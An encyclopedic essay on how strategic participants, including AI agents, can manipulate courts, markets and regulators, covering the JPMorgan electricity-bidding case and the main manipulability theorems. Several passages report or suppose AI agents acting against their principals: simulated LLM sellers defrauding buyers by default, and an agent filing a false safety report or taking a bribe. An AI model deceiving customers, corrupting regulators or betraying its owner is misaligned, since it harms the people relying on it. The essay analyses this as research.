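# Manipulation of Courts, Markets and Regulators by Strategically Capable AI

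## Institutions as sets of rules, and the question of strategic participants

Courts, markets and regulators apply rules to the claims, prices and reports that people and firms submit, producing judgments, trades and permits. Participants can often get a better result by misrepresenting their wishes or information, which economists call manipulation. Doing this well has usually taken expertise and a lot of time. AI systems can supply the expertise and do the work for less money, and since the early 2020s lawyers, economists and computer scientists have been studying how this affects institutions designed for human participants.

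### A payment rule in the California electricity market

An electricity case from 2010 that did not involve AI shows what a determined search of a rulebook can yield. The facts come from the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity in the United States. A trading subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan Chase admitted them in a settlement but neither admitted nor denied breaking any law.

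California's grid operator runs an auction each day for the next day's power. Plant owners name their prices, software picks the plants, and owners normally receive the market price. If the market price is lower than a chosen plant's bid, the operator pays the owner the difference. For example, if a plant bids $50 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $30, the owner receives another $20 per megawatt-hour. These "make-whole" payments protect owners who bid in good faith and would otherwise run at a loss.

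JPMorgan held the rights to some gas plants that cost more to run than the market usually paid. From January to August 2010, two of them lost money and seldom ran. In September, JPMorgan's traders changed the bids. The operator's rules let an owner ask up to twice the estimated cost for the energy a plant makes at its lowest stable output, so the traders asked about $90 when the market averaged $30 to $35. For all output above that level they bid minus $30, the lowest price allowed, in effect paying the operator to take the power. Together the two prices looked cheap, so the operator's software often picked the plants. The next day the traders priced the upper block slightly above the going rate, and the operator often turned the plants back down to minimum. Under the make-whole formula, the operator then paid the full $90 for the minimum output, and the firm also kept the market revenue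 for the same energy.

On 22 September one plant lost $34,605 at market prices and collected $159,987 in make-whole payments. Over the seven months to March 2011 the two plants together lost $7.6 million at market prices and made $27 million after the payments.

The operator asked FERC to close the gap in March 2011, and FERC agreed, but by then the traders had devised other strategies. FERC counted 12 in all, 10 of which began while its investigation was under way. In one of them, the traders bid minus $30 for the last hours of a day and $999 for the hours just after midnight. The software settled each day separately, and a power plant cannot stop at once, so the operator paid $999 for the energy the plant produced while it was shutting down, when the market price was about $12. The firm's bidding led to five urgent rule changes before the firm settled for $410 million. California ISO's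 *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) credits the grid operator's own monitors with detecting the bids.

FERC's investigators also found out how the traders had learned this. The traders tried bids, read the operator's daily reports on how the software had handled them, and could soon predict its responses. This is trial and error against a fixed set of rules, and a machine can do much of it.

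### Basic terms

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the actions or reports of participants into an outcome. If the reports are *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, the outcome is *f*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), where the function *f* is the mechanism. Each participant has *preferences*, meaning a ranking of the possible outcomes, and often some private information such as a cost. A *sincere* report states the participant's preferences and any private information truthfully. *Manipulation* is acting or reporting insincerely to get a better outcome for oneself.

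In an auction for a single item where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, a bidder who values the item at 100 gains nothing by winning with a bid of 100. If the best rival bid is 60, a bid of 61 wins and leaves a gain of 39. Bidding below one's true value in this way is manipulation in the technical sense, though nobody considers it wrong. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, bidding 100 gives a gain of 40, and no other bid could do better, whatever the rivals do. Economists call a mechanism *strategy-proof* when no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Mechanism design is the field that looks for rules under which participants do best by reporting truthfully. Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (United Nations University, 2026) lists spectrum licences and kidney donation among its uses. Strategy-proof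 rules are scarce, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that none exist for non-dictatorial voting over three or more possible winners.

The auction also shows that manipulation takes knowledge. The bidder who lowers their bid to 61 has to know or guess well that the rival is bidding 60. *Strategic sophistication* is a participant's ability to find and carry out a profitable manipulation. A *barrier to manipulation* is anything that keeps participants from using a possible manipulation, such as cost, missing information or fear of punishment.

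A *loophole* is a course of action that satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. JPMorgan's first strategy is an example, since its bids stayed within the rulebook's price limits. *Market manipulation* is a legal category that covers trading or making statements to create a false price or a false impression of demand. FERC pursued the bank under a broad ban on manipulation, which covers conduct that no specific rule forbids. FERC had deliberately left the ban broad because it thought no list of prohibited acts could be complete.

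### Courts, markets and regulators as mechanisms

| Institution | Who acts | What they submit | What comes out | A possible manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Parties, lawyers, witnesses | Claims, evidence, legal argument | Judgments, settlements, precedents | Filing a weak claim because the other side will pay to be rid of it |
| Market | Buyers and sellers | Bids, offers, orders | Prices and trades | Bidding low to trigger a payment outside the market |
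| Regulator | Regulated firms, rivals, the public | Data, applications, test results, comments | Rules, permits, penalties | Handing over true figures that answer a different question |

The court fits the definition least neatly of the three. In her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield says a constitution needs surrounding rules on who may make an argument, what evidence counts, how nine judges resolve a disagreement, and how those judges are chosen. A court therefore has a mechanism, but part of it is human judgment, and nobody can write down *f* in advance.

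Real institutions also overlap. JPMorgan took part in an electricity market and, at the same time, in the process that wrote and policed the market's rules. When the grid operator's monitors asked about the bank's bids, its staff said they wanted the plants picked and were responding to the real-time market, but they did not mention the make-whole payments. When asked for the spreadsheets it used to judge profitability, the bank first sent accounting reports that its bidding team did not use. The operator later fined it $486,000 for producing the relevant spreadsheets late.

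### The proposal of institutional alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want, but people want different things. Developers commonly ask many people to choose between a model's answers and train the model on their choices. Combining these choices into one standard is a problem in social choice, where Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of merging rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of modest conditions all at once. *Position* (2026) raises the more mundane objection that, in practice, "aggregate preference" means the preferences of whoever happened to be paid for annotation.

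*Institutional alignment* is the aim of making AI follow a society's laws, norms and institutions instead of individual preferences. Part of its appeal is that institutions already settle disagreements. For example, a court can close a dispute even if both parties still think they were right.

Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has done the most to develop the idea, and her argument relies more on the incompleteness of instructions than on Arrow. In the talk she borrows an example from the AI safety literature. A robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its training didn't cover vases. A human porter working on the same terms would walk around it. The porter foresees that the employer might dock the pay, or that colleagues will think less of someone who smashes things, and so treats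 avoiding the vase as part of the contract even though nobody wrote it down.

Hadfield takes this further in an essay with Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The laws and norms that fill the gaps in a contract have gaps too, because a rule general enough to last cannot cover every case. Societies therefore keep what the essay calls classification institutions, from village councils to supreme courts, which declare conduct acceptable or punishable. Their rulings bind because ordinary people act on them, for instance by refusing to trade with a firm that ignores court orders, and each person does so partly because they expect others to. On this account a norm is an equilibrium of behaviour that can change, so a list of values fixed in a model during training would go out of date.

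An AI system therefore needs to be able to work out what its community will accept and what it will punish. The essay calls this normative competence and distinguishes it from normative compliance, which means keeping to the community's standards even where a breach would probably go unpunished. The distinction is important for manipulation because an agent that predicts sanctions very well but is indifferent to the reasons behind them is almost ideally suited to finding loopholes. The essay acknowledges that a competent agent could still deviate in ways that are hard to detect. To guide agents, it proposes new bodies in which citizens' panels or juries would maintain written standards that an agent could consult before acting.

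Current models seem weak even on competence. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer model in a group of models that debated difficult exam questions. The group shared its reasoning only with those who followed an unstated, arbitrary rule, such as using a made-up word for "because". Newcomers given a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to pick up the rule, even when the newcomer was a frontier model. Adding a component for inferring norms helped considerably, but the models then copied the group's meaningless habits along with its rule, and kept copying them when the experimenters penalised it. These results concern unwritten rules that were arbitrary by design, and a model may do far better with a written statute.

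Others who reject preferences as the target disagree about what should replace them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes normative standards suited to an AI system's social role. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) holds that AI and the institutions around it both need aligning, and that this should be done together. *Position* warns that a legitimate process can produce bad norms, and majorities have endorsed many such norms. Another worry is that an institution may not stay sound once AI systems fill it, however faithfully they follow its rules.

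### The question, and three claims within it

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, an early statement of the problem, the computer security specialist Schneier (2021) extends the word "hack" to any move that follows a system's rules while subverting their intent, whether in software or a tax code. Finding a hack has taken expertise, time, creativity and luck, and the people who look for them also worry about punishment and reputation. Schneier expected AI to lack these limits. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, similarly describe the legal framework of markets as "built by and for human agents". Together, the two papers raise the question of what happens when these limits disappear, if institutions resisted manipulation partly because their participants had them.

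Discussions of the manipulation of institutions tend to conflate the claims that it is possible, that AI makes it common, and that it does serious damage, although each claim needs different evidence.

Whether an institution can be manipulated depends on its rules. A theorem or a single worked example, like the California bids, can show that manipulation is possible, but not how often it happens. Many voting rules have stayed in use for generations although a clever voter could exploit them.

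Whether AI makes manipulation common depends on what AI participants do, and the evidence is mixed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports simulated markets for credence goods, such as car repairs, where the buyer cannot tell whether the expert's advice was honest. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. They behaved dishonestly by default, but they also played badly by the standard of strategic theory. Sellers ignored the incentives that their own markups created and regularly offered deals on which the customer should expect to lose. These results are a reason not to assume that AI participants are strategically skilled, but a more capable model could well be both skilled and dishonest.

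Whether participants manipulate a market is a separate question from how much harm results. Despite the fraud in the same simulations, prices were lower and efficiency was generally higher than in comparable experiments with people, though a few sellers took most of the customers. Harm can also occur without manipulation. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) recalls George Akerlof's analysis of markets where sellers know more than buyers. Buyers who reason correctly about why a seller is selling may stay away, and trade then stops. In the paper's own simulation, the same agents gained or lost depending on the market's rules.

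The harm a manipulation does depends heavily on how quickly someone notices it and repairs the rule. JPMorgan's staff projected profits of $1.5 to $2 billion by 2018 if the first strategy kept working across their California plants. The monitors caught it within months, and Californian customers eventually got $124 million back. But that one firm kept the operator and the regulator busy for two years. Schneier doubted that any government could cope with hundreds of new tax loopholes at once.

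### AI as a tool and AI with an objective of its own

An *AI participant* is an AI system that acts in an institution, either on behalf of a person or firm or to pursue its own objective. Most of the evidence so far concerns AI as a tool, such as when a litigant has a chatbot draft a motion or a firm sets software to price its goods. Any manipulation in these cases serves the user's ends, and AI has changed only what is practical for the user to do.

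*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a shift from such tools towards agents that pursue complex goals over time with little oversight. An agent can work unsupervised without having an objective of its own. One told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform may run for months and still be pursuing its owner's goal, by means the owner never chose and might have forbidden. An observer cannot always tell whether an agent is pursuing its owner's goal or its own. Hadfield and Koh write of AI agents in general that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

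A scenario in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates the difference. An AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A supplier with a record of late deliveries wants a new contract and offers to file a false safety report against the retailer's competitor. If the agent accepts, it corrupts a regulator's information for its owner's benefit. If the supplier instead offers to send money to the agent's own crypto wallet and the agent takes it, the agent is acting for itself, and the retailer is among the victims.

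The distinction matters most for punishment. A court filing needs a signature, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that the signer is responsible for it, a safeguard that automated trading lacks. A fine can still deter misconduct when a person or firm is responsible for the AI. But Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal regimes hold anyone liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent. They discuss registering every agent to an accountable person, or letting people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a corporation. Suing the agent would work only if it held assets that a court could seize.

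## What the manipulability theorems prove, and which institutions they cover

In the 1970s and 1980s, economists and philosophers proved that almost any set of rules for making a group decision gives someone, in some situation, a reason to act insincerely. Their proofs depend on conditions that elections meet more fully than courts, markets or regulators do.

### An election with five voters

Suppose five people choose among options A, B and C by the Borda count, a scoring rule that gives an option 2 points for each first place on a ballot, 1 point for each second place and nothing for third. Ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. Three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If everyone votes sincerely, A gets 6 points from its three first places. B gets 3 points from A's supporters and 4 from its own, and wins with 7. C gets 2.

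Now one of A's supporters submits the ballot A, C, B instead. B drops to 6 points, tying with A, and A wins the tie-break. The voter gets her favourite elected by lying about which of the other two options she prefers. She could foresee this only by knowing or guessing how the others would vote.

A better scoring rule would not solve the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, in papers of 1973 and 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, in the version that Reny (2001) proves in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, comes to this:

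If at least three options can win and voters may submit any ranking of them, every strategy-proof rule that picks one winner from the rankings has a dictator.

A dictator here is a voter whose first choice always wins, whatever the others report. Each condition matters, because without it strategy-proof rules exist:

- **At least three possible winners.** With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, since a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option. A rule that ignores all but two names on a long list is strategy-proof for the same reason, but it is of little use.
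- **All rankings allowed.** The rule has to work for every ranking a voter might hold. If some rankings never occur, a rule may be safe for the rest.
- **No element of chance.** The same ballots always produce the same single winner.
- **No dictator.** Dictatorship is strategy-proof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot matters.

### Why the theorem holds

Reny's proof starts from a property called monotonicity. If A wins under a strategy-proof rule, A must still win after some voters change their ballots without moving any option from below A to above it. Suppose instead that one voter makes such a change, from ballot L to ballot M, and the winner changes from A to B. A voter whose true ranking is L must prefer A to B, or she would gain by submitting M. Since the change moved nothing from below A to above it, M also places A above B. But then a voter whose true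 ranking is M would gain by submitting L, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

So an option at the top of every ballot wins. The option wins on some set of ballots, and by monotonicity it keeps winning when every voter moves it to the top and reorders the rest.

Suppose every voter ranks A first and B last, so that A wins. We then go through the voters one at a time, raising B one place at a time to the top of each ballot. B must win once it is at the top of every ballot, so the winner changes from A to B at some voter, whom we call the pivotal voter. By monotonicity, the change happens just as B passes A on that voter's ballot.

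Majority voting also has a voter who tips the result, so the existence of a pivotal voter proves little by itself. Reny next moves A towards the bottom of everyone else's ballot and uses monotonicity again to show that A keeps winning while the pivotal voter ranks it first and B second. The last step needs the third option, C, which every voter now ranks above B. B cannot win, because if it did, it would still have to win after everyone moved C to the top, when C must win. With B excluded, A wins even when everyone except the pivotal voter ranks it last. Any other set of ballots on which she ranks A first is at least as favourable to A, so A wins there too.

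The pivotal voter can therefore always get A elected. By the same argument, every other option also has a dictator, and these dictators must all be the same person, since two different ones could demand different winners.

Reny prints this proof next to an almost identical proof of Arrow's theorem about merging rankings, to show that the two theorems share the same logic. Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (2009) formalises two proofs of Arrow's theorem so that a computer can check them, derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's, and discusses gaps he found in the published literature.

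### Gibbard's theorem for any set of rules

Gibbard's 1973 paper, *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, covers what he called game forms. A game form gives each player a set of possible strategies and assigns an outcome to every combination of them. A strategy can be a lawsuit, a month of electricity bids or a lobbying campaign, including plans for responding to what others do. This makes the paper more relevant to courts and markets than a theorem about ranked ballots, which has little direct bearing on institutions that do not collect them.

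Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, calls a game form *straightforward* if every player, whatever their preferences, has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best regardless of what the other players do. The 1973 theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

Adding a clerk turns any straightforward game form into a voting rule. Each player gives the clerk a ranking of the outcomes, and the clerk plays that player's dominant strategy for that ranking. Nobody can gain by giving a false ranking, so the voting rule is strategy-proof. If three or more outcomes are possible, the rule has a dictator, and it follows with a little more work that the same player can dictate the outcome of the original game.

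In most game forms, no action is obviously the sincere one. A plaintiff deciding where to sue, for example, isn't reporting a preference. The theorem establishes that, unless there is a dictator, some player with some preferences has no strategy that is best whatever the others do. That player benefits from predicting the others and working out a reply, which is why strategic sophistication is valuable under almost any rules.

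The theorem assumes that players might have any preferences over the outcomes, and that the strategies open to them don't depend on the facts of the case. Many real institutions don't meet these assumptions.

### The revelation principle

The clerk example also explains the revelation principle. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, traces the first version of this result to the same 1973 paper. A *direct mechanism* asks participants only to report their private information. In an *equilibrium*, each participant's behaviour is a best reply to everyone else's. According to the principle, any equilibrium outcome under any rules can also be produced by a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

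Suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium each bids half their value, so a bidder with a value of 80 bids 40. The auctioneer could instead ask for their values, give the item to the bidder who reports the higher one, and charge the winner half of what they reported. If the rival is truthful, a bidder with a value of 80 who reports 80 wins with probability 0.8 and gains 40 from winning, for an average gain of 32. Reporting 60 gives an average of 0.6 × 50 = 30, and reporting 100 gives 1 × 30 = 30. Truthful reporting is now the best choice, but only because the auctioneer halves the values that bidders used to halve themselves. The winner and the price are the same as before.

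The general proof works the same way. If someone could gain by reporting false information to the direct mechanism, they could have gained in the original one by acting like a person for whom that information was true.

Economists use the revelation principle mainly to prove limits, because if no truthful direct mechanism can reach a goal, no other mechanism can either. The principle does not show that clever design will remove the harm from manipulation. It also guarantees only that truth-telling is one equilibrium, possibly among many. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites work on a simple trading rule with infinitely many equilibria, some as good as any mechanism can achieve and others in which all the gains from trade are lost.

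### Rules that use chance

A voting rule that uses a lottery can be strategy-proof without a fixed dictator. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes a rule that draws one ballot from a hat and elects its first choice. With the five voters above, A would win with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. No voter could gain by lying, since a ballot has an effect only if it is drawn. Another rule in the paper draws two options at random and chooses between them by majority vote.

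Gibbard called these rules unattractive. He also proved that every strategy-proof rule that turns rankings into probabilities is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or restricts the result to two fixed options. If there are at least three options, and the rule must never elect an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative, the only strategy-proof rules are lotteries that pick one voter to act as dictator.

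Such lotteries can miss a compromise that every voter would prefer to the lottery. Suppose two voters each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.9. Drawing a ballot gives each voter 0.5 on average, and the compromise never wins because neither voter ranks it first. Gibbard showed that any strategy-proof rule that never misses such a compromise has a dictator. His 1978 paper extended the analysis to game forms whose outcomes depend on chance.

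### Restricted preferences and payments

Sometimes we can rule out some of the rankings voters might hold. Suppose residents of a town are choosing a speed limit, and each has an ideal figure and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. If five residents want 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the town can adopt the middle figure, 40. The resident who wants 50 gains nothing by reporting 90, because the middle figure stays at 40, and reporting 10 would move it to 30, further from what she wants. The average is also 40 but is much easier to manipulate, since the resident who wants 60 could raise it to 60 by reporting 160. The median rule works only when the options lie along one line for everybody, which may not be true of a regulation that settles several questions at once.

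Payments are another escape. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms make truthful reporting a dominant strategy by charging people according to what the others report. Suppose three farmers are considering a shared drain that costs $100 and is worth $50, $40 and $30 to them. Each reports a value, and they build the drain if the reports add up to more than $100. Each then pays the cost minus the total of the other two reports.

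The farmer with a value of $50 pays $100 − $70 = $30. Her report affects whether the farmers build the drain, but not what she pays if they do. If she reported less than $30, she would stop the project and lose a gain of $20. If the drain were worth only $20 to her, exaggerating enough to get it built would leave her $10 worse off.

The three farmers pay $30, $20 and $10, which leaves the drain $40 short. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that VCG payments typically don't match the cost, and that sharing out any surplus would destroy the incentive to be truthful. Strategy-proofness also protects only against manipulation by participants acting alone. If the two farmers with the highest values each add $10 to their reports, each reduces the other's payment by $10. A single owner running several AI participants could arrange this without trusting a partner.

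### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A sale between two people shows how much the budget matters. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) uses the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Ideally the piano changes hands whenever Peter values it more than Erika does. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can guarantee this under the following conditions:

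- The two can trade only with each other, and each cares only about having the piano and about money.
- Each knows their own value but not the other's. The two values are independent, and either person might turn out to value the piano more.
- Either may refuse to take part.
- The seller receives what the buyer pays, with no subsidy from outside.

Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000. Erika and Peter each write down a price, and if his is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both wrote down their true values, they would trade whenever Peter's value was higher than Erika's. But if Erika asks slightly more than her true value, she loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a better price on the rest. Peter has the same reason to bid slightly less than his true value.

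In the best equilibrium, Erika asks two-thirds of her value plus $250, and Peter offers two-thirds of his plus about $83. If the piano is worth $400 to her and $600 to him, she asks $517 and he offers $483. They fail to trade, although a price of $500 would have left each of them $100 better off. A sale happens only if Peter's value is at least $250 above Erika's. On average, they miss 7 in every 16 worthwhile sales. The missed sales are the ones with the least to gain, so Erika and Peter lose only about 16% of the total possible gains from trade.

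Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other mechanism does better in this case. VCG would get every worthwhile sale made, but only with outside money. If the piano were worth $400 to Erika and $700 to Peter, he would pay $400, she would receive $700, and somebody else would have to provide the remaining $300.

In this example, two naive, honest traders do better in total than two skilled ones. If buyers and sellers both used software that shaded every price optimally, they might trade less than before, with neither side gaining an advantage.

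Whether participants can refuse to take part also matters a great deal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 1979 mechanism that achieves full efficiency and balances the budget, but only if participation is compulsory. It suggests that the right to refuse may help explain why French villages, which required unanimous agreement, drained their marshes and enclosed their fields much later than English ones.

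### Evidence that participants cannot forge

The results so far assume that people can make any claim without penalty, so a person with low costs can say whatever a person with high costs would say. This assumption doesn't hold when claims require evidence that only some people have. For example, a tenant who has paid the rent can produce a bank record of the payment, but one who hasn't would have to forge it. A court that accepts only the record can reach the right answer without relying on either party's honesty.

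In 1986, the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied mechanisms in which the truth limits what a participant can claim. Jesse Bull and Joel Watson later analysed documents that a participant can show or withhold but cannot fake. Some outcomes that cannot be achieved through talk alone can be achieved with evidence.

The usual revelation principle can also fail. A participant may have been honest under the original rules only because a false claim required a document they did not have. A direct mechanism that asks only for a report removes that safeguard.

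This escape has limits even when every document is genuine, because a party can hold back records that hurt its case and some facts leave no record. The escape also depends on forgery remaining difficult or risky.

### How well the theorems fit each institution

Gibbard–Satterthwaite applies literally when a body within an institution votes on three or more options, as when a panel of judges decides whether to uphold a judgment, reverse it or order a new trial, or a commission chooses among several draft rules. Splitting the decision into a series of two-way votes doesn't rule out manipulation, because Gibbard's 1973 theorem also covers procedures with several stages. How closely the theorem applies to other institutional decisions varies.

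**Markets.** The theorem does not cover most markets, because they involve money. Someone bidding for a painting always prefers a lower price to a higher one, so bidders do not hold every possible ranking of the outcomes. This restriction allows the second-price auction to be strategy-proof even though it has many possible outcomes and no dictator.

The results that apply are Myerson–Satterthwaite and an earlier theorem by Leonid Hurwicz. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy with voluntary participation, no mechanism can both make honesty a dominant strategy and realize all the gains from trade. When many buyers bid for private goods, the incentive to misreport can shrink towards zero, according to research cited by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. For public goods such as clean air, having more participants often makes the problem worse.

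A strategy-proof auction can also be manipulated when bidders care about more than what they win and pay in it. Suppose a firm values a licence at 40 and knows its rival will bid 60. In a second-price auction, the firm could bid 59 instead of 40 to make the rival pay 19 more. JPMorgan's bids in California made sense only because of the make-whole payments that followed the auction. Simple private-value models also don't cover most market manipulation, because in them no trader can mislead another about what an asset is worth.

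In court, a judge has to establish what happened and what the law requires, rather than combine the parties' preferences. Those preferences are usually obvious, since the plaintiff wants more money and the defendant wants to pay less. A party's options also depend on the facts, because only some parties have genuine evidence to show. The theory of evidence is therefore a better guide to fact-finding than Gibbard–Satterthwaite, which offers only an analogy.

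*A Theory of Loopholes* (Katz, 2010) compares exploiting a legal loophole to choosing which options get voted on, and concludes that a lawyer who does it deserves no more blame than a shrewd parliamentarian. That comparison is also an analogy, but *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (Katz and Sandroni, 2022) proves a separate theorem about law. It represents a legal system as a function that takes the options open to a person and returns the legal ones. A person can manipulate the system, without lying or breaking the law, by adding or removing options until something illegal becomes legal. In one of the paper's examples, a person facing a deadly attack may kill the attacker only if escape is impossible, so someone who wanted to kill lawfully would have a reason to block their own escape.

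A legal system is immune to such moves only if it works like a single list that ranks every conceivable option and permits whichever available ones rank highest. Katz and Sandroni use the defence of duress to show that real law does not work this way. The law lets a person choose freely between suffering severe pain and losing their own manuscript, so those two options would have to rank equally. It also excuses someone who helps in a bank robbery to avoid severe pain, so the robbery would have to rank equally with the pain. A single list would therefore rank the robbery equally with losing the manuscript and permit helping in the robbery to save it, but the law does not excuse that.

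This theorem concerns what is logically possible in a model where people give up nothing to change their options. In practice, few people can arrange to be cornered by an attacker, and a court may ask how they got there. Katz and Sandroni reply that rules against evasion can limit the problem but not eliminate it.

Regulators often need information that only the regulated firm has. In 1982, David Baron and Roger Myerson applied the revelation principle to this problem, using the case of a monopolist whose costs the regulator cannot see.

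Suppose a regulator orders goods from a firm whose cost is either $10 or $20 a unit. If it orders 100 units at $20 from any firm that claims high costs, a low-cost firm can make $1,000 by lying. To get a truthful report, the regulator must let an honest low-cost firm earn at least that much. Ordering only 40 units from firms that claim high costs cuts the reward for lying to $400, but the regulator then gets too little output when costs really are high. The best scheme balances the lost output against the extra profit the public pays a low-cost firm to report truthfully.

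*The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* (2007) applies the same reasoning to pollution. Firms that claim high costs for cutting emissions must be given a reason to keep their activity low, or every firm will make the claim. In the California auction, a plant that bid high normally ran less, but JPMorgan's two-part bids let its plants run more often and still collect the high price.

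Gibbard–Satterthwaite is again only an analogy when a regulator weighs the arguments in a public consultation instead of counting supporters. Consultation looks more like voting, but weighing arguments is not a voting rule.

### What the theorems leave out

Gibbard calls a voting rule manipulable if someone could gain by misreporting in even one logically possible situation. Such situations may be rare. If the Borda election had 100 times as many voters, 300 would rank the options A, B, C and 200 would rank them B, C, A. B would beat A by 700 points to 600, and no single voter could change the result. One hundred of A's supporters would have to place B last to produce the tie that lets A win. They would need a way to coordinate, and each would have to trust the others to go through with it.

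The theorems also do not measure how hard a manipulation is to find. A's supporter in the small election needed good information about four other ballots and some simple arithmetic. Manipulating other rules can require far more information, and for some the calculation is also difficult.

A successful manipulation is also not always harmful. In the five-voter election, the lie made A win instead of B, and three of the five voters like A best.

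But suppose all three of A's supporters have the same idea and submit A, C, B. B's two supporters anticipate this and submit C, B, A to stop A from winning. C then wins with 7 points to A's 6 and B's 2. All five voters prefer B to C, so they would all have been better off if everybody had voted sincerely.

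## Why institutions that can be manipulated often were not

The theorems prove that someone, in some situation, can gain by acting insincerely. That person still has to find the manipulation, predict what everyone else will do, have the resources to carry it out, and escape punishment. Institutions that relied on these difficulties are at risk from participants who are better at strategy. Others were safe because no single participant, however clever, had much to gain.

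### Finding the manipulation

*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) suggested that a voting rule could be safe in practice if working out how to exploit it took too long. A voter ranking 20 candidates can submit about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different ballots, far too many to test one by one.

For many rules, though, they found a quick way for a voter who knows the other ballots to work out whether she can get her favourite elected, and how. She puts her favourite first, then fills each lower place with any candidate she can put there without that candidate beating her favourite. If no remaining candidate can go in the next place, no ballot will get her favourite elected. In the five-voter Borda election, A's supporter would put A first, see that B would still win if placed second, and put C second instead. With 20 candidates, the method takes at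 most a few hundred checks. It also works for plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate, and for Copeland's method, which scores candidates by the head-to-head contests they win and lose.

The shortcut fails for a variant of Copeland's method used by chess federations, which breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each player beat. In an election run this way, moving a favourite up the ballot can also help a rival who beat the favourite, because it raises the rival's tie-break score. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is *NP-complete*. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method always finds them quickly.

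Bartholdi and James Orlin soon proved the same for the single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland uses to elect its president. When STV elects one winner, it repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes that candidate's ballots to each voter's next choice, until somebody has a majority.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, however. A few contrived elections may be very hard to manipulate while ordinary ones are easy. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) shows that, when every ballot is equally likely, a randomly chosen voter who swaps her ballot for a random one gains with probability at least some constant divided by the number of voters. The exceptions are rules that are close to a dictatorship or almost always pick from the same two options. With three options there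 are only six possible ballots, so a voter could try them all.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for four or more options, but only for rules that treat every option alike. Breaking ties alphabetically violates that condition. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the condition.

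These theorems are weaker than they sound. Mossel and Rácz give a formula for the minimum share of elections that somebody can manipulate, and for ten voters and three options that minimum is below 1 in 10¹⁸⁵. The true share may be far higher, since they didn't try to find the best possible minimum. Their formula does rule out a share that shrinks exponentially as elections grow. Friedgut and colleagues point out that real votes are not spread evenly over all rankings, and that manipulation could be easy for a few voters and hard for everyone else.

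*An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh 2010) provides better practical evidence. Walsh wrote a program that either finds a way for a single voter to manipulate an STV election or proves that there is none, and ran it on millions of simulated elections. Some used random ballots, and others drew on real votes, including those of ten teams of scientists choosing a trajectory for a NASA spacecraft. Almost all the elections were easy to solve. With 128 candidates, the worst-case formula for an earlier algorithm gives more than 10²⁶ steps, but Walsh's program examined about 159,000 possibilities on average and took three minutes on a Pentium 4. With 32 candidates, it took a tenth of a second. The harder elections were mostly ones in which the voter had little chance of changing the result.

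Some coalitions face a harder problem. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm studied coalitions whose members' votes carry different weights, like those of shareholders with different holdings. To elect their candidate, the members may have to split their votes so evenly between two rivals that neither gets ahead. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum is NP-complete, so the coalition's problem is hard, again in the worst case, under Borda and STV even with three candidates.

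The difficulty of computing how to manipulate a vote was therefore a weak barrier long before language models existed, because ordinary software could do the computation. The results provide little evidence about courts or rulebooks. A litigant doesn't choose from a finite list of ballots, so finding a promising move may have been the hard part.

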